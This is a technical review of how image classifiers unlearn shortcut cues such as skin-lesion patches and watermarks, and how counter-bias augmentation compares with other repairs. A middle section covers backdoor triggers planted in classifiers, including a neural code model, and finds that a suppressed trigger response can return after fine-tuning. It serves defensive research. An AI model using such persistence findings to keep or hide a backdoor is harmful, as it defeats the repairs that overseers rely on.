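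The comparison isn't exact, because the training settings differed and the inserted artefacts may have too. The choice of artefact strongly affects the result. In the 2022 study, the five frames switched 129 predictions on average, with a standard deviation of 119 and a median of 77, so replacing one frame could change the average considerably. Thin frames usually moved predictions towards "benign" and large ones towards "malignant".

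The 2020 experiment also supports the finding that DenseNet originally relied on frames. In that experiment, which used a separately trained DenseNet121, adding a frame switched the prediction to "malignant" for 22% of benign images. In the 2023 study, a frame switched about a quarter of all predictions, nearly all from benign to malignant. The 2020 result makes it less likely that one bad training run made the 2023 network unusually sensitive to frames.

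However, all these skin-lesion experiments come from overlapping teams, and the 2025 paper reuses the 2023 results rather than independently replicating them. In their 2026 reproducibility study, Delzer and Bender describe a later variant, Right Reason ClArC, as generally better than A-ClArC, but they are assessing earlier research and did not repeat these experiments. A stronger test would have another group train the same networks several times, with and without pasting, until performance on clean images stopped improving, and then insert a larger set of new artefacts.

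## How quickly is the cue unlearned?

Fine-tuning takes computing time, and a developer has to decide when to stop. A simple calculation predicts that a classifier's reliance on a cue falls quickly at first and then slowly, and that accuracy recovers well before the reliance is gone. An accuracy curve can therefore make unlearning look faster than it is.

### The expected course

Suppose a logistic regression classifier has to separate two classes, A and B, and a cue originally came with class A. The core feature adds a fixed margin *m* = 2 to the score of the correct class, and the cue adds *w* to the score of class A. When the cue is present, the correct class has a net margin of *m* + *w* on a class A picture and *m* − *w* on a class B picture, where the cue favors the wrong class.

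Each training step changes a weight in proportion to the classifier's errors. The error is σ(*w* − *m*) on a class B picture with the cue, which pulls *w* down, and σ(−*w* − *m*) on a class A picture with the cue, which pushes *w* up. If pasting has split the pictures with the cue equally between the classes, the average downward pull is

$$g(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\sigma(w-m) - \sigma(-w-m)\right]$$

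At *w* = 4, the two errors are 0.88 and 0.002, so the pull is 0.44. At *w* = 0 they are equal and the pull is zero.

Let η be the learning rate and *q* the share of all training pictures that contain the cue. Each training step then lowers *w* by about η*q*·*g*(*w*). Adding up the steps gives the times below, in units of 1/(η*q*) steps. The third column is the probability that the classifier gives the correct class for a class B picture with the cue. Without the cue, it would be 88%.

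| Cue weight *w* | Pull | Probability of the correct class | Time since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.44 | 12% | 0 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 50% | 5.8 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 73% | 11.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 82% | 18.2 |
| 0.25 | 0.03 | 85% | 24.8 |
| 0 | 0 | 88% | never quite reached |

Each halving of *w* takes about six units. The first six therefore remove a weight of 2, and the next six remove only 1.

Accuracy would follow a different curve on a test set with the cue pasted into every picture. This classifier gets every class B picture with the cue wrong while *w* is above 2 and right once *w* is below 2, so all the lost accuracy returns in the first 5.8 units, when half the cue's weight still remains. Real pictures vary in their margins, so accuracy would recover more gradually, but it would still not reflect the last part of the decline in *w*, which the average change in the model's output would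 show.

### Paste rate and learning rate

Doubling either the learning rate or the share of pictures with the cue halves the number of steps needed to unlearn it. With a learning rate of η = 0.1 and the cue in 20% of pictures, *w* falls from 4 to 2 in about 290 steps and reaches 0.25 after about 1,240. Raising the learning rate only helps up to a point, because very large steps overshoot and can damage what the model has learned about the core features.

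These figures assume that only *w* changes. If training also adjusts the classifier's constant *b*, raising the paste rate helps less. Going from 20% to 40% shortens the final phase by about a quarter instead of a half, and going above 40% lengthens it again. At 100%, *b* can cancel the cue's effect, so if *b* starts at zero, *w* falls from 4 to 2 and stops, with *b* at −2.

A larger margin also slows the end of unlearning. With *m* = 4, the pull at *w* = 1 is 0.02 instead of 0.11, because a network that is already confident about the core features makes few errors on pasted pictures for training to correct.

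### Heatmaps after one, five and ten epochs

An early version of the A-ClArC experiments shows roughly how unlearning proceeds in a real network. In *Analyzing ImageNet with Spectral Relevance Analysis*, Anders, Marinč and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned a VGG-16 network on 6,500 training pictures from five ImageNet classes, including garbage trucks. They fine-tuned one copy on the original pictures and another on pictures that all had the garbage-truck watermark, then compared heatmaps after one, five and ten epochs.

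They report that the network trained with the added watermark stopped relying on it from the first epoch and gradually shifted to the truck's storage container. The comparison network still used the watermark after ten epochs. Final accuracies on a test with the watermark pasted onto every image were consistent with this, at 99.8% for the first network and 96.4% for the second. The order of events fits the calculation, but the published heatmaps cover only two images.

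The other artefacts behaved less predictably. When rounded white corners were added to every picture, they soon stopped raising the network's score for "stole", but with further training they began to lower it. According to the calculation, their effect should have stopped at zero. The overshoot may have occurred because every picture had the corners, so a constant could offset any weight on them and the data didn't favour a weight of zero.

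The researchers cut out a few mannequin heads and pasted them at varying positions. The network stopped using the head in one of two test pictures but not in the other, where its reliance on the head sometimes increased. Pasted examples correct the network's reliance only on features they share with the natural cue, so a head that looks unlike the pasted ones may keep its influence however long training lasts.

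In the later experiments on 100 classes, Anders and colleagues measured accuracy throughout training and compared heatmaps with those of the original network every two epochs. The garbage-truck watermark consistently lost influence in the network trained with pasted copies, while in the comparison network it lost influence only weakly, at the second epoch. Yet the two networks had similar accuracy in the fully pasted test throughout training. The calculation predicts this for a cue that starts with *w* below *m*, because its weight can shrink without changing any answers.

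When the researchers added the cue to internal activations instead, the mountain-bike heatmaps changed in the same places throughout fine-tuning and only the strength of the change varied, as would happen if the network were steadily unlearning a single feature. In the comparison network, both the places and the strength varied. The researchers don't estimate how fast the unlearning happened.

Measuring once per epoch may also be too infrequent to show how quickly the cue is unlearned. ImageNet has about 1,300 training pictures per class, so one epoch on 100 classes covers about 130,000 pictures, and at a paste rate of 20%, about 26,000 of them have the cue. Much of the unlearning could happen before the first measurement. An epoch in the five-class experiment was only a twentieth as long, so epoch counts from the two experiments aren't directly comparable.

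### Removing a planted trigger in one epoch

Security researchers have measured this more precisely when repairing backdoors. They fine-tune the model on correctly labeled pictures that contain the attacker's pattern, or trigger. *Evolutionary Trigger Detection and Lightweight Model Repair Based Backdoor Defense* (2024) explains that this stops the model from associating the trigger with the attacker's target class.

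Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, tested this on six models. They fine-tuned each model for one epoch on 10% of its original training data (all of it for PubFig, a small collection of faces), after adding the trigger to a fifth of the pictures. A defender usually doesn't know the trigger, so they also tried a reconstructed version, the smallest pattern they could find that sends pictures of every other class to the target class. As a control, they fine-tuned on clean pictures alone.

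The table shows the attack success rate, which is the share of pictures with the original trigger that the model assigns to the target class.

| Model | Before repair | Original trigger added | Reconstructed trigger added | Clean pictures only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.9% | 0.3% | 0.6% | 93.4% |
| Traffic signs | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 95.7% |
| YouTube faces | 97.2% | 0.0% | 6.7% | 95.1% |
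| PubFig faces | 97.0% | 1.4% | 6.1% | 93.3% |
| Trojan Square (faces) | 99.9% | 0.0% | 3.7% | 10.9% |
| Trojan Watermark (faces) | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

In the first four models, the attacker had planted the trigger through the training data. Fine-tuning these models on clean pictures barely weakened the trigger's effect, so the improvement came from the pictures with the trigger, not from extra training. In the calculation above, clean pictures don't change *w* because they don't contain the cue.

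The two Trojan models are different. Their attacker designed the trigger to activate a few particular units in the network, which Wang and colleagues suggest ordinary fine-tuning easily resets.

The repair reduced accuracy on clean pictures only slightly in most models. The largest loss was for traffic signs, where accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points with the reconstructed trigger and 6.5 with the original. But fine-tuning on clean pictures alone lowered traffic-sign accuracy by 4.5 points, so further training on a small sample probably caused much of the loss.

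One epoch was therefore enough to stop the trigger from determining the predicted class. The trigger may still have had some influence that attack success didn't capture, because attack success, like accuracy, only changes when the predicted class changes.

Wang and colleagues also found that the result generally didn't depend much on the amount of data or the share of pictures with the trigger. This is consistent with the prediction that a higher paste rate speeds up unlearning. If every setting had made the trigger too weak to change answers by the end of the epoch, they would all have looked equally successful, even if some had got there sooner.

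### How a natural cue differs from a planted trigger

These results probably don't apply directly to a watermark or a coloured patch. An attacker who plants a trigger usually changes the labels, so the trigger has to outweigh the core features. But a natural cue appears on correctly labelled pictures, where the core features already predict the right label.

Suppose the same simple classifier has already learned the core feature, with *m* = 2, but gives the cue no weight. Its error on a class B picture with the trigger and the label A is 0.88, which pushes *w* up strongly. Its error on a class A picture with a natural cue is only 0.12. If equal shares of the training pictures have each pattern, a planted trigger reaches *w* = 4 in about 11 units of time, while a natural cue takes about 400. In practice, a natural cue can gain weight much faster early in training, before the network has learned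 the core features, but a planted trigger is still likely to end up stronger.

When the cue is a strong trigger, the repair has a large, visible effect, such as cutting attack success from 99.9% to 0.3%. A weaker natural cue may lose half its weight in about the same time without visibly changing accuracy.

A planted trigger is also easier to reproduce than mannequin heads or skin patches, which vary from picture to picture. In the four models with poisoned training data, the trigger was the same small pattern each time.

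### Does the response come back?

A model can stop using a cue without losing the ability to detect it, as with the frozen layers in Anders and colleagues' experiments on internal activations. *Eliminating Backdoors in Neural Code Models for Secure Code Understanding* (2024) reports that changing only the last layer of a model for program code removed a trigger's effect. The earlier layers also stayed the same, so later training might reconnect the cue to a class.

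Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) find in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* that removing a model's response to one known pattern can leave its responses to other patterns in place.

There is direct evidence that a suppressed response can return, but it comes from a different kind of repair. Hsieh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks using Activation-Guided Model Editing*, suppressed triggers by rescaling weights in the later layers of four networks. This often stopped the networks from recognising the target class at all, so the researchers fine-tuned them for one epoch to restore that ability. The table shows the results when they did this using only clean pictures, without knowing the trigger.

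| Network | Attack success before editing | After editing | After fine-tuning | Target-class accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 94.5% | 0.3% | 23.1% | 55.0% |
| VGG16 | 96.3% | 0.0% | 92.2% | 57.8% |
| MobileNetV3 | 95.7% | 6.1% | 84.7% | 46.5% |
| EfficientNetV2-S | 89.7% | 0.0% | 1.7% | 4.6% |

In VGG16 and MobileNetV3, most of the response to the trigger came back, even though none of the fine-tuning pictures contained it. Both networks seem to have kept the link between the trigger and the target class while they were unable to predict that class. EfficientNetV2-S's low response to the trigger may not mean that it unlearned the link, because it recognised only 4.6% of clean pictures of the target class after fine-tuning and so would rarely predict that class with or without the trigger.

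When Hsieh and colleagues knew the trigger, they fine-tuned on both clean pictures and pictures with the trigger. Attack success then returned to only 4.4% in VGG16 and 26.3% in MobileNetV3. The editing step was also different, so the added pictures may not explain the whole improvement.

Pasting the cue into other classes trains the network to give the right answer when the cue is present, so the correction may last longer than one made by rescaling weights. None of these experiments tests this by training a classifier with pasted cues, fine-tuning it on other data and checking again whether it relies on the cue. They also don't compare the speed of unlearning across a range of natural cues and networks.

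In the simple classifier, what happens to *w* after the correction depends on the later training data. Pictures without the cue don't change *w* directly, although in a deep network they can change other weights that affect the response. If the developer goes back to the original data, where only class A has the cue, *w* rises again. It takes about 49 units to rise from 0 to 2, compared with 5.8 to fall from 4 to 2, because the classifier already gets most of those pictures right using the core feature. During further training, a developer can prevent this return by keeping pasted pictures in the data, and can repeat the insertion test afterward to check.

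## Does accuracy on new data improve?

A classifier that no longer reacts to pasted stickers is not necessarily better at recognising cancer. Three different claims are possible about a repaired model, and each needs its own test:

- It no longer responds to the pasted cue. An insertion test or a fully pasted test can check this.
- It does better on natural pictures in which the cue is misleading, such as a malignant lesion photographed beside a real patch. Worst-group accuracy on unedited pictures measures this.
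- It is more accurate at new sites, such as another hospital. This requires pictures collected there, with whatever cues they happen to contain.

The first claim can be true of a model even when the other two are false. The model might ignore patches but rely on rulers, or it might have learned too little about lesions to do well without a shortcut. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out that the usual evaluation mainly confirms that a model avoids a known shortcut, and doesn't assess whether it uses features relevant to the task.

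### Why the usual test score can fall

Suppose the core feature alone gives the right class for 80% of pictures, a shortcut cue agrees with the label for 95%, and their errors are independent. The most accurate classifier for this data follows the cue whenever the two disagree, while a perfectly repaired classifier follows the core feature.

| How often the cue agrees with the label | Accuracy before repair | Accuracy after repair |
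|---|---|---|
| 95% (the usual test set) | 95% | 80% |
| 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 50% | 50% | 80% |
| 5% | 5% | 80% |

The repair lowers accuracy by 15 points on the usual test set and raises it by 30 points at a site where the cue is uninformative. It would also lower accuracy at any new site where the cue still matched the label more than 80% of the time.

In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) built an extreme case by adding four marks (a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating) to small photographs of cats and dogs. Each mark agreed with the label 95% of the time. Ordinary training reached 99.2% accuracy on test pictures with the same correlations but 0% in the worst group. Training with all four marks randomised raised worst-group accuracy to 70.9%. Although the repair worked, accuracy on the correlated test pictures must have fallen by roughly 26 points, because the animals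 alone support only about 73%.

The same gap between the two kinds of test can occur with medical scans. In *SpurBreast*, Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) selected breast MRI images so that all the training and validation images with tumours came from scanners of one magnetic strength, and all those without came from scanners of another. People can't see the difference between images from the two scanner strengths. Two networks scored 99% on the validation images, but only 52% and 55% on images from 150 other patients, where scanner strength did not reveal whether there was a tumour. Networks trained on randomly chosen patients scored about 80% on the same test. The study didn't test a repair, and all the scans came from one hospital, but a developer who fixed this fault could expect the validation score to drop by about 20 points.

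### Adding people and removing tennis rackets

Natural photographs are a better test of whether a repair helps. *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar, 2021) used COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with an outline around each object. A classifier trained on COCO detected 86.6% of tennis rackets in pictures with a person and 41.2% in pictures without one. When the researchers removed the people from pictures that had both a person and a racket, the classifier's prediction changed 63% of the time.

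Their method, SPIRE, edits training pictures until the object and the cue are independent. They illustrate it with 200 pictures, half of which contain the object:

| Contents of the picture | Original pictures | After SPIRE |
|---|---|---|
| Racket and person | 90 | 90 |
| Racket only | 10 | 90 |
| Person only | 10 | 90 |
| Neither | 90 | 90 |

The 160 extra pictures come from four kinds of edit, 40 from each. SPIRE removes the person or the racket from pictures that have both, and adds a person or a racket to pictures that have neither. Only adding a person is counter-bias augmentation.

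On the full COCO collection, where most objects are rare, SPIRE uses different rules. If a cue tends to accompany the object, as people accompany rackets, SPIRE only removes things from images. If the object tends to be absent when the cue is present, SPIRE adds the cue. For example, if a model has learned that a cat means there is no tie, SPIRE adds cats to pictures with ties and to an equal number without. This is close to pasting a sticker into the classes that lack it. Using equal numbers keeps the model from learning traces of the editing as a new cue.

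Plumb and colleagues measure accuracy only on natural pictures, so a model can't score well by recognising edits. They report that SPIRE beat earlier methods when the cue no longer helped, and also improved results on two other datasets, UnRel and SpatialSense, without further training. They consider this notable because most methods don't improve robustness to natural changes in the data. But much of SPIRE's editing removes objects, so its success is only partial evidence for adding them.

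*Discover and Cure* (2023) automates the search for cues. Its method, DISC, searches a library of concepts, such as beds or wrinkled textures, for those whose influence is unstable across subsets of the data. It then mixes the suspect concepts into other classes. If cats usually appear on beds, the model also trains on dogs combined with beds. DISC has the same aim as counter-bias augmentation, but it adds a general concept instead of copying one artefact. It can only correct cues that its library covers.

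### When fixing one cue strengthens another

Most benchmarks contain only one deliberate cue, so they can't show whether a repaired model has switched to another. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced UrbanCars to test this. Each picture shows a car pasted onto a town or country background, with a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, on the right. The model must tell "urban" cars, such as sedans, from "country" ones, such as trucks. In training, the background and the second object each match the car's class 95% of the time, so both mismatch in only 0.25% of the pictures.

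The table shows how much accuracy changes, in percentage points, when one or both cues are misleading.

| Training method | Usual accuracy | Misleading background | Misleading object | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| CF+F, which edits the pictures | 96.8% | −16.0 | +0.4 | −19.4 |
| GroupDRO, given background labels | 96.0% | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
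| Balanced subset, given object labels | 93.1% | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| Li and colleagues' remedy | 96.7% | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |

The trade-off was severe for the methods that used labels for only one cue. Balancing the second object, for example, almost quadrupled the loss from a misleading background. Editing the pictures with CF+F increased the background loss by only 0.7 points and reduced the loss by almost 50 points when both cues were misleading.

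### A watermark on every kind of picture

Li and colleagues also studied a natural cue, the Chinese-character watermark on ImageNet's carton pictures, which Anders and colleagues had tested earlier. The watermark appears on many of the training pictures of cartons but on none of the validation ones. ResNet-50, a standard network, recognised only 48% of the validation cartons, compared with 76% accuracy across all classes. To create a test set called ImageNet-W, the researchers added a transparent watermark to every validation picture. ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%.

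They then retrained the network's last layer with watermarks added to random training pictures, which is nearly the simplest form of counter-bias augmentation. For comparison, they also tried changing the texture or background of training pictures. In the table, the carton column shows how many points carton accuracy rises when the test pictures have a watermark. The background column shows how much accuracy falls when an object appears on a background from a random class instead of its own.

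| Augmentation | Ordinary accuracy | Effect of watermark, all classes | Effect of watermark, cartons | Background loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.39% | −25.40 | +30 | −5.19 |
| Watermark | 76.32% | −5.78 | +14 | −5.34 |
| Texture | 75.94% | −25.93 | +36 | −5.66 |
| Background | 76.03% | −25.01 | +36 | −4.67 |
| All three, one last layer | 76.03% | −6.71 | +18 | −5.08 |
| All three, separate last layers | 76.25% | −6.18 | +10 | −3.82 |

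Adding watermarks removed more than three-quarters of the accuracy loss and barely changed ordinary accuracy. The background loss grew by 0.15 points, which Li and colleagues count as increased reliance on another shortcut. That increase is small and could easily be due to chance.

The increase from +30 to +36 for cartons is also small, because ImageNet has 50 validation pictures per class and six points equal only three pictures. The background augmentation slightly reduced the watermark's effect across all classes. The evidence that one repair strengthens another shortcut is therefore much stronger on UrbanCars than on ImageNet.

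The proposed remedy, Last Layer Ensemble, trains a separate last layer for each kind of augmentation and another on unedited images. A small classifier predicts which kind of change a test image shows and gives more weight to the matching layer. Li and colleagues designed it this way because augmentations can conflict. For example, changing an image's texture can make a watermark stand out more.

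A single last layer trained on all three augmentations did better than ordinary training on every measure of reliance tested. Separate layers helped further, mainly with cartons, textures and backgrounds. A developer could reasonably try the single layer first.

These watermark results concern pasted cues. If accuracy on ordinary cartons rose above 48%, that would be more direct evidence that the repair helps with new pictures.

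### How a repair can remove accidental help

Alavi explains the trade-off with a simple model in which the core feature and the cues vote. Each has a strength *s*, and the model is right if the total for the correct class is positive:

$$M = s_{\text{core}} + \sum_{\text{helpful cues}} s_j - \sum_{\text{misleading cues}} s_j$$

Randomising a cue in training removes its vote. Suppose the core feature has a strength of 3, the background 4 and a watermark 2.

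| Test picture | No repair | Watermark randomised | Both randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues helpful | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Only the watermark misleading | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| Only the background misleading | 1 | −1 | 3 |
| Both misleading | −3 | −1 | 3 |

Before the repair, the watermark and the core feature together could outweigh a misleading background. Without the watermark's contribution, the model gets the third kind of picture wrong. It still gets the fourth kind wrong, so repairing the watermark alone makes this model worse. If the core feature had a strength of 5, it would outweigh the background on its own, and randomising the watermark would be enough.

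In this model, randomising more cues never lowers worst-group accuracy, but it can lower accuracy in other groups. Alavi tested this prediction on a version of Waterbirds with watermarks on some pictures. Randomising only the watermark lowered accuracy on pictures where only the background was misleading from 91.9% to 86.2%. Worst-group accuracy still rose from 66.5% to 85.8%, and randomising both cues raised it to 98.2%.

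The edits also have to preserve the object. When Alavi randomised only the backgrounds but deliberately put the wrong bird in 5% of the edited pictures, worst-group accuracy dropped from 93.4% to 63.4%.

Learning to ignore some cues doesn't teach a network to ignore others. In a version of the cat and dog experiment with eight cues, randomising four of them lowered accuracy by 42.4 points on pictures where only the other four were misleading. Real cues may interact in more complicated ways than simple addition. *MiMu* (2025), which tries to correct several shortcuts at once, describes the effects of these interactions as still unknown. On UrbanCars, *Inference Dynamics* (2026) found that resetting a network's internal activations corrected background cues more completely than cues from accompanying objects.

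### Where these benchmarks stand now

The early scores on these benchmarks are out of date. Alavi's comparison gives more recent worst-group accuracies, all with a ResNet-50:

| Benchmark | Ordinary training | Highest score | How it was reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.1% | 94.0% | Exact background edits |
| UrbanCars | 20.0% | 94.1% | Exact edits to both cues |
| CelebA | 44.8% | 89.9% | Retraining the last layer with group labels |
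| Spawrious, one-to-one | 55.1% | 80.1% | GroupDRO with group labels |
| Spawrious, many-to-many | 34.1% | 46.5% | Generated edits |

Exact edits have nearly solved Waterbirds and UrbanCars, but the harder of the two Spawrious versions remains difficult. In both versions, the cue is the location behind the dog. Alavi is the study's only author and used AI assistants to draft the proofs and run the experiments, so independent replication would be valuable.

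The exact edits are possible because Waterbirds and UrbanCars consist of composite pictures. When a program generated the edits, scores fell to 80.0% on Waterbirds and 72.0% on UrbanCars. CelebA is the only benchmark in the table made of ordinary photographs, and generated edits didn't help there. The model trained with them scored 42.8%, compared with 43.5% for a model trained the same way without edits. In two of three runs the system kept no edits, so the CelebA result shows that usable edits were hard to produce, but not whether training on good ones would help.

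ImageNet-W has also become less difficult for larger models. In Li and colleagues' tests, the least affected model, without any repair, lost only 3.1 points of accuracy when the watermark was added, but the watermark still raised its accuracy on cartons by 18 points.

### New cameras and microphones

Accuracy at new sites depends on more than one cue. *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (Gao, Sagawa and colleagues, 2023) studies models that identify animals in pictures from fixed wildlife cameras. Backgrounds differ between cameras in irrelevant features, such as the number of trees, and in useful ones, such as the type of habitat, since a wild elephant is very unlikely to be in a Guatemalan forest. Gao and colleagues argue that training should randomise the irrelevant features and keep the useful ones.

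They support this with a linear regression model. Suppose there are *D* training sites and *p* features that vary between sites, of which only *k* are useful. With few sites, a model can learn that particular irrelevant details go with particular habitats, and more pictures from the same sites won't correct this. Let *U* be the extra error of a model that ignores all the site features, compared with the best possible model. The extra errors with other kinds of training are then:

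$$\text{no augmentation} \geq U\left(1-\frac{D}{p}\right)$$

$$\text{randomise only the irrelevant features} \leq U\left(\frac{1}{D}+\frac{2(k+2)\log(4Dk)}{D(1+\gamma^2 r)^2}\right)$$

γ² is how much the features vary between sites relative to how much they vary within a site, and *r* is a constant between 0 and 1. The second bound holds when there are enough sites for the chosen *r*, and both bounds assume unlimited pictures from each site.

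For example, with 250 sites, 500 irrelevant features, five useful ones, γ² = 10 and *r* = 0.3, the extra error is at least 0.50*U* without augmentation and at most about 0.03*U* when training randomises only the irrelevant features. Randomising all the site features makes the extra error exactly *U* for any number of sites, because the model can no longer use habitat.

To apply this to real pictures, Gao and colleagues cut out each animal and pasted it onto a background from a camera that had also recorded its species. For bird recordings, they pasted each call into another recording from the same region. The table shows results at cameras and microphones that weren't in the training data. The scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each species.

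| Training | Wildlife cameras | Bird recordings |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 30.2% | 27.8% |
| Best competing method | 33.3% | 31.8% |
| Paste onto any background | 34.7% | 33.7% |
| Paste only where the habitat is suitable | 36.5% | 37.8% |

Keeping the habitat realistic helped, as the theory predicts. Pasting onto any background still achieved about 70% of the full gain for wildlife and 60% for birds, although the theory suggests it could be worse than no augmentation. The theory assumes unlimited pictures per site. In simulations with only 5,000 examples, randomising every site feature also beat ordinary training when there were few sites.

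Pasting onto any background is closer to counter-bias augmentation because it spreads each background across all the species. The version that performed better deliberately keeps part of the link between background and species. A sticker beside a mole is a simpler case because the sticker contains no useful information to preserve.

For tumour detection, Gao and colleagues randomly varied the colour of the stain on microscope slides. Accuracy at a new hospital was 90.5%, compared with 75.3% for the best competing method. Their method changes a cue at random in every class but doesn't copy it from one class to another, so it is less similar to pasting an artefact.

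Better starting models have since scored higher. The same study fine-tuned CLIP, a large network trained on pictures with captions. Without targeted augmentation, CLIP scored 96.0% on the tumour slides and 43.5% on the wildlife pictures, higher than any of the smaller models. Targeted augmentation raised these scores to 97.1% and 45.5%, but the choice of starting model mattered more.

### Repainting the skin around a lesion

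A more recent medical test had a less encouraging result. In *CAMEO*, Attia and Mukherjee (2026) trained models to distinguish melanoma from other lesions using HAM10000, a collection of 10,015 images that mostly show light skin. Their program locates the lesion with heatmaps and repaints the surrounding skin in a different tone, leaving the lesion unchanged. The main version adds repainted images to both classes equally. Like background swapping, this varies the cue throughout the data instead of copying an artefact into the class that lacks it.

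The repair made the model less sensitive to the surrounding skin. The researchers repainted the skin around 150 test lesions in six tones, and the repair reduced the share of predictions that switched from 19.8% to 5.4%. Over five training runs, the average accuracy lost on repainted pictures fell from 8.2 points to 2.1, with no loss on the usual test set.

Realistic skin tones weren't necessary. A model trained with random textured backgrounds scored 81.6% on the repainted test, compared with 81.0% for the main version. An earlier version with a flat colour scored only 56.4%, perhaps because the flat colour became a new cue.

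The researchers also tested the models on 100 images of dark skin from the ISIC archive, half of them melanomas. None were from HAM10000.

| Training data | Usual test | Dark-skin images |
|---|---|---|
| Full dataset, unedited | 74.3% | 82% |
| Balanced subset, unedited | 84.8% | 64% |
| Balanced subset, both classes repainted | 83.6% | 66% |
| Full dataset, only melanomas repainted | 79.5% | 63% |

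The improvement from 64% to 66% is a difference of two pictures, so it is not evidence of better accuracy. The model trained on the full, unedited dataset did much better, despite scoring lowest on the usual test. Attia and Mukherjee suggest that its 6,998 training images covered a wider range of appearances than the 1,548 in the balanced subset.

Adding repainted melanomas to the full dataset lowered accuracy on dark skin from 82% to 63%. In that version only melanomas had artificial skin, so the model could have learned to use the editing itself as a cue. The extra pictures also changed the balance between the classes, so the repainting may not have caused the whole drop.

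Attia and Mukherjee attribute much of the poor performance to images unlike anything in the training data, and a statistical filter put 37 of the 100 images in that category. On the other 63, the repaired model did worse than both unedited models, although Attia and Mukherjee conclude that it was comparable or better. It classified 79.4% of them correctly, compared with 81.0% for the unedited model trained on the same balanced subset and 85.7% for the one trained on the full dataset. It gave a random melanoma a higher score than a random non-melanoma 68% of the time, compared with 80% and 86% for the unedited models.

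## How does it compare with removing the cue, rebalancing the data or penalising its use?

Counter-bias augmentation adds the cue to classes that lack it. A developer can instead remove the cue from the training data, block it inside the network, penalise the network for responding to it, or give more weight to examples in which the cue is misleading. Each method needs something different, such as a mask of the cue, a label for every image that contains it, or natural examples that break the correlation.

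### Taking the cue out of the training data

The simplest way to remove the cue is to discard every image that contains it. In the ISIC data, this would remove 8,973 images, or 41% of the collection. Discarding only some of them wouldn't help. No malignant image has a patch, so any patches that remained would still perfectly predict "benign".

Nauta and colleagues kept the images and painted over the patches. They took a hole-filling network trained on celebrity faces and trained it further on lesion images without patches, hiding random ellipses near the edges so that it learned to fill holes with skin. They then used it to replace every patch in the training data and trained a second classifier on the result.

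| Test | Trained on original images | Trained on painted-over images |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant, as photographed: correct | 88.6% | 83.9% |
| Malignant, patch inserted: correct | 19.1% | 51.2% |
| Benign, without a patch: correct | 53.7% | 58.6% |
| Benign, patch painted over: correct | 78.8% | 99.3% |
| Average change in probability when a patch is inserted | 0.462 | 0.206 |

The repair more than halved the effect of a patch, but the second classifier still missed almost half the malignant lesions when a patch was present. Its training images contained no patches, so it hadn't learned to ignore them. Nauta and colleagues suspect that it reacted unpredictably to an unfamiliar object. Pasting patches into malignant training images would address this directly, but they didn't try it.

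The rise from 78.8% to 99.3% may have occurred because, with the patches gone, the classifier had to learn what those lesions look like. Alternatively, it may have learned to associate traces of the filling program with "benign", although there was little evidence of this in the test with randomly filled ellipses.

Bissoto, Valle and Avila had raised doubts about correcting skin-lesion classifiers before this experiment, in their 2020 study *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models? Not So Fast*.

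### Blocking the cue inside the network

Projective Class Artifact Compensation (*P-ClArC*) uses the same formula as A-ClArC and the same direction *v* in the network's activations, but takes *z* from examples *without* the cue, so it moves every picture to the average level of those examples. The developer inserts this step permanently between two layers, so later layers always receive the same level along *v*. The basic version needs no further training, so it suits cases where retraining would take too much computation.

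P-ClArC assumes that useful features lie at right angles to the cue. *Reactive Model Correction* (Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a network that uses striped hurdles to recognise horses. Blocking the hurdle direction may also weaken the stripe feature, which the network needs to recognise zebras. Suppose the hurdle direction is (1, 0), the stripe direction is (0.6, 0.8), and *z* is zero. A zebra image with activations (3, 4) has a stripe level of 5. P-ClArC changes the activations to (0, 4), which lowers the stripe level to 3.2.

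An inaccurate direction adds to the damage. Bareeva and colleagues measured how closely estimated directions matched the actual change in activations when they added a cue. They used cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Vectors that follow how activations vary with the cue, estimated from ordinary examples in the dataset, scored 0.56 for a green box in artificial bird pictures and 0.47 for light reflections on skin. Estimating them from the same pictures with and without the cue raised the scores to 0.82 and 0.62. A linear classifier's weights scored lower in every case, from 0.04 to 0.34.

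Their remedy, *R-ClArC*, applies the correction only when it seems necessary. The network first processes the picture normally. If it predicts a class associated with the cue, or if a separate detector finds the cue, the later layers run again with the correction. So when the network classifies a picture as a zebra, it keeps the information about the stripes. Bareeva and colleagues report that this limits the harm while keeping reliance on the cue low. However, the network can still use a cue that the detector misses.

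### Penalising the network for using the cue

Another approach adds a term to the loss that grows when the network relies on the cue. Rieger and colleagues did this for ISIC by penalising the importance the network gave to the patch regions during training. According to Nauta and colleagues, that study found a modest increase in performance, whereas painting over the patches made no meaningful difference overall. The two studies' networks performed differently from the start, so these results aren't directly comparable.

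Such a penalty needs a mask for each cue. If the cue is a change in brightness, the mask covers the whole picture, including the object. Right Reason ClArC (*RR-ClArC*), introduced in *From Hope to Safety*, avoids masks by penalising the response along *v* instead:

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda\left(\nabla_x f(x)\cdot v\right)^2$$

The first term is the usual classification loss, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient ∇ₓ*f*(*x*) gives how much the output would change if each activation rose slightly. Its dot product with *v* is the effect of a small step in the cue's direction. If *v* is (0.6, 0.8) and the gradient is (2, −1), the product is 0.4 and the penalty is 0.16λ. If the gradient is (4, −3), the product is zero. The output still depends on both activations, but a small step along *v* does not affect it.

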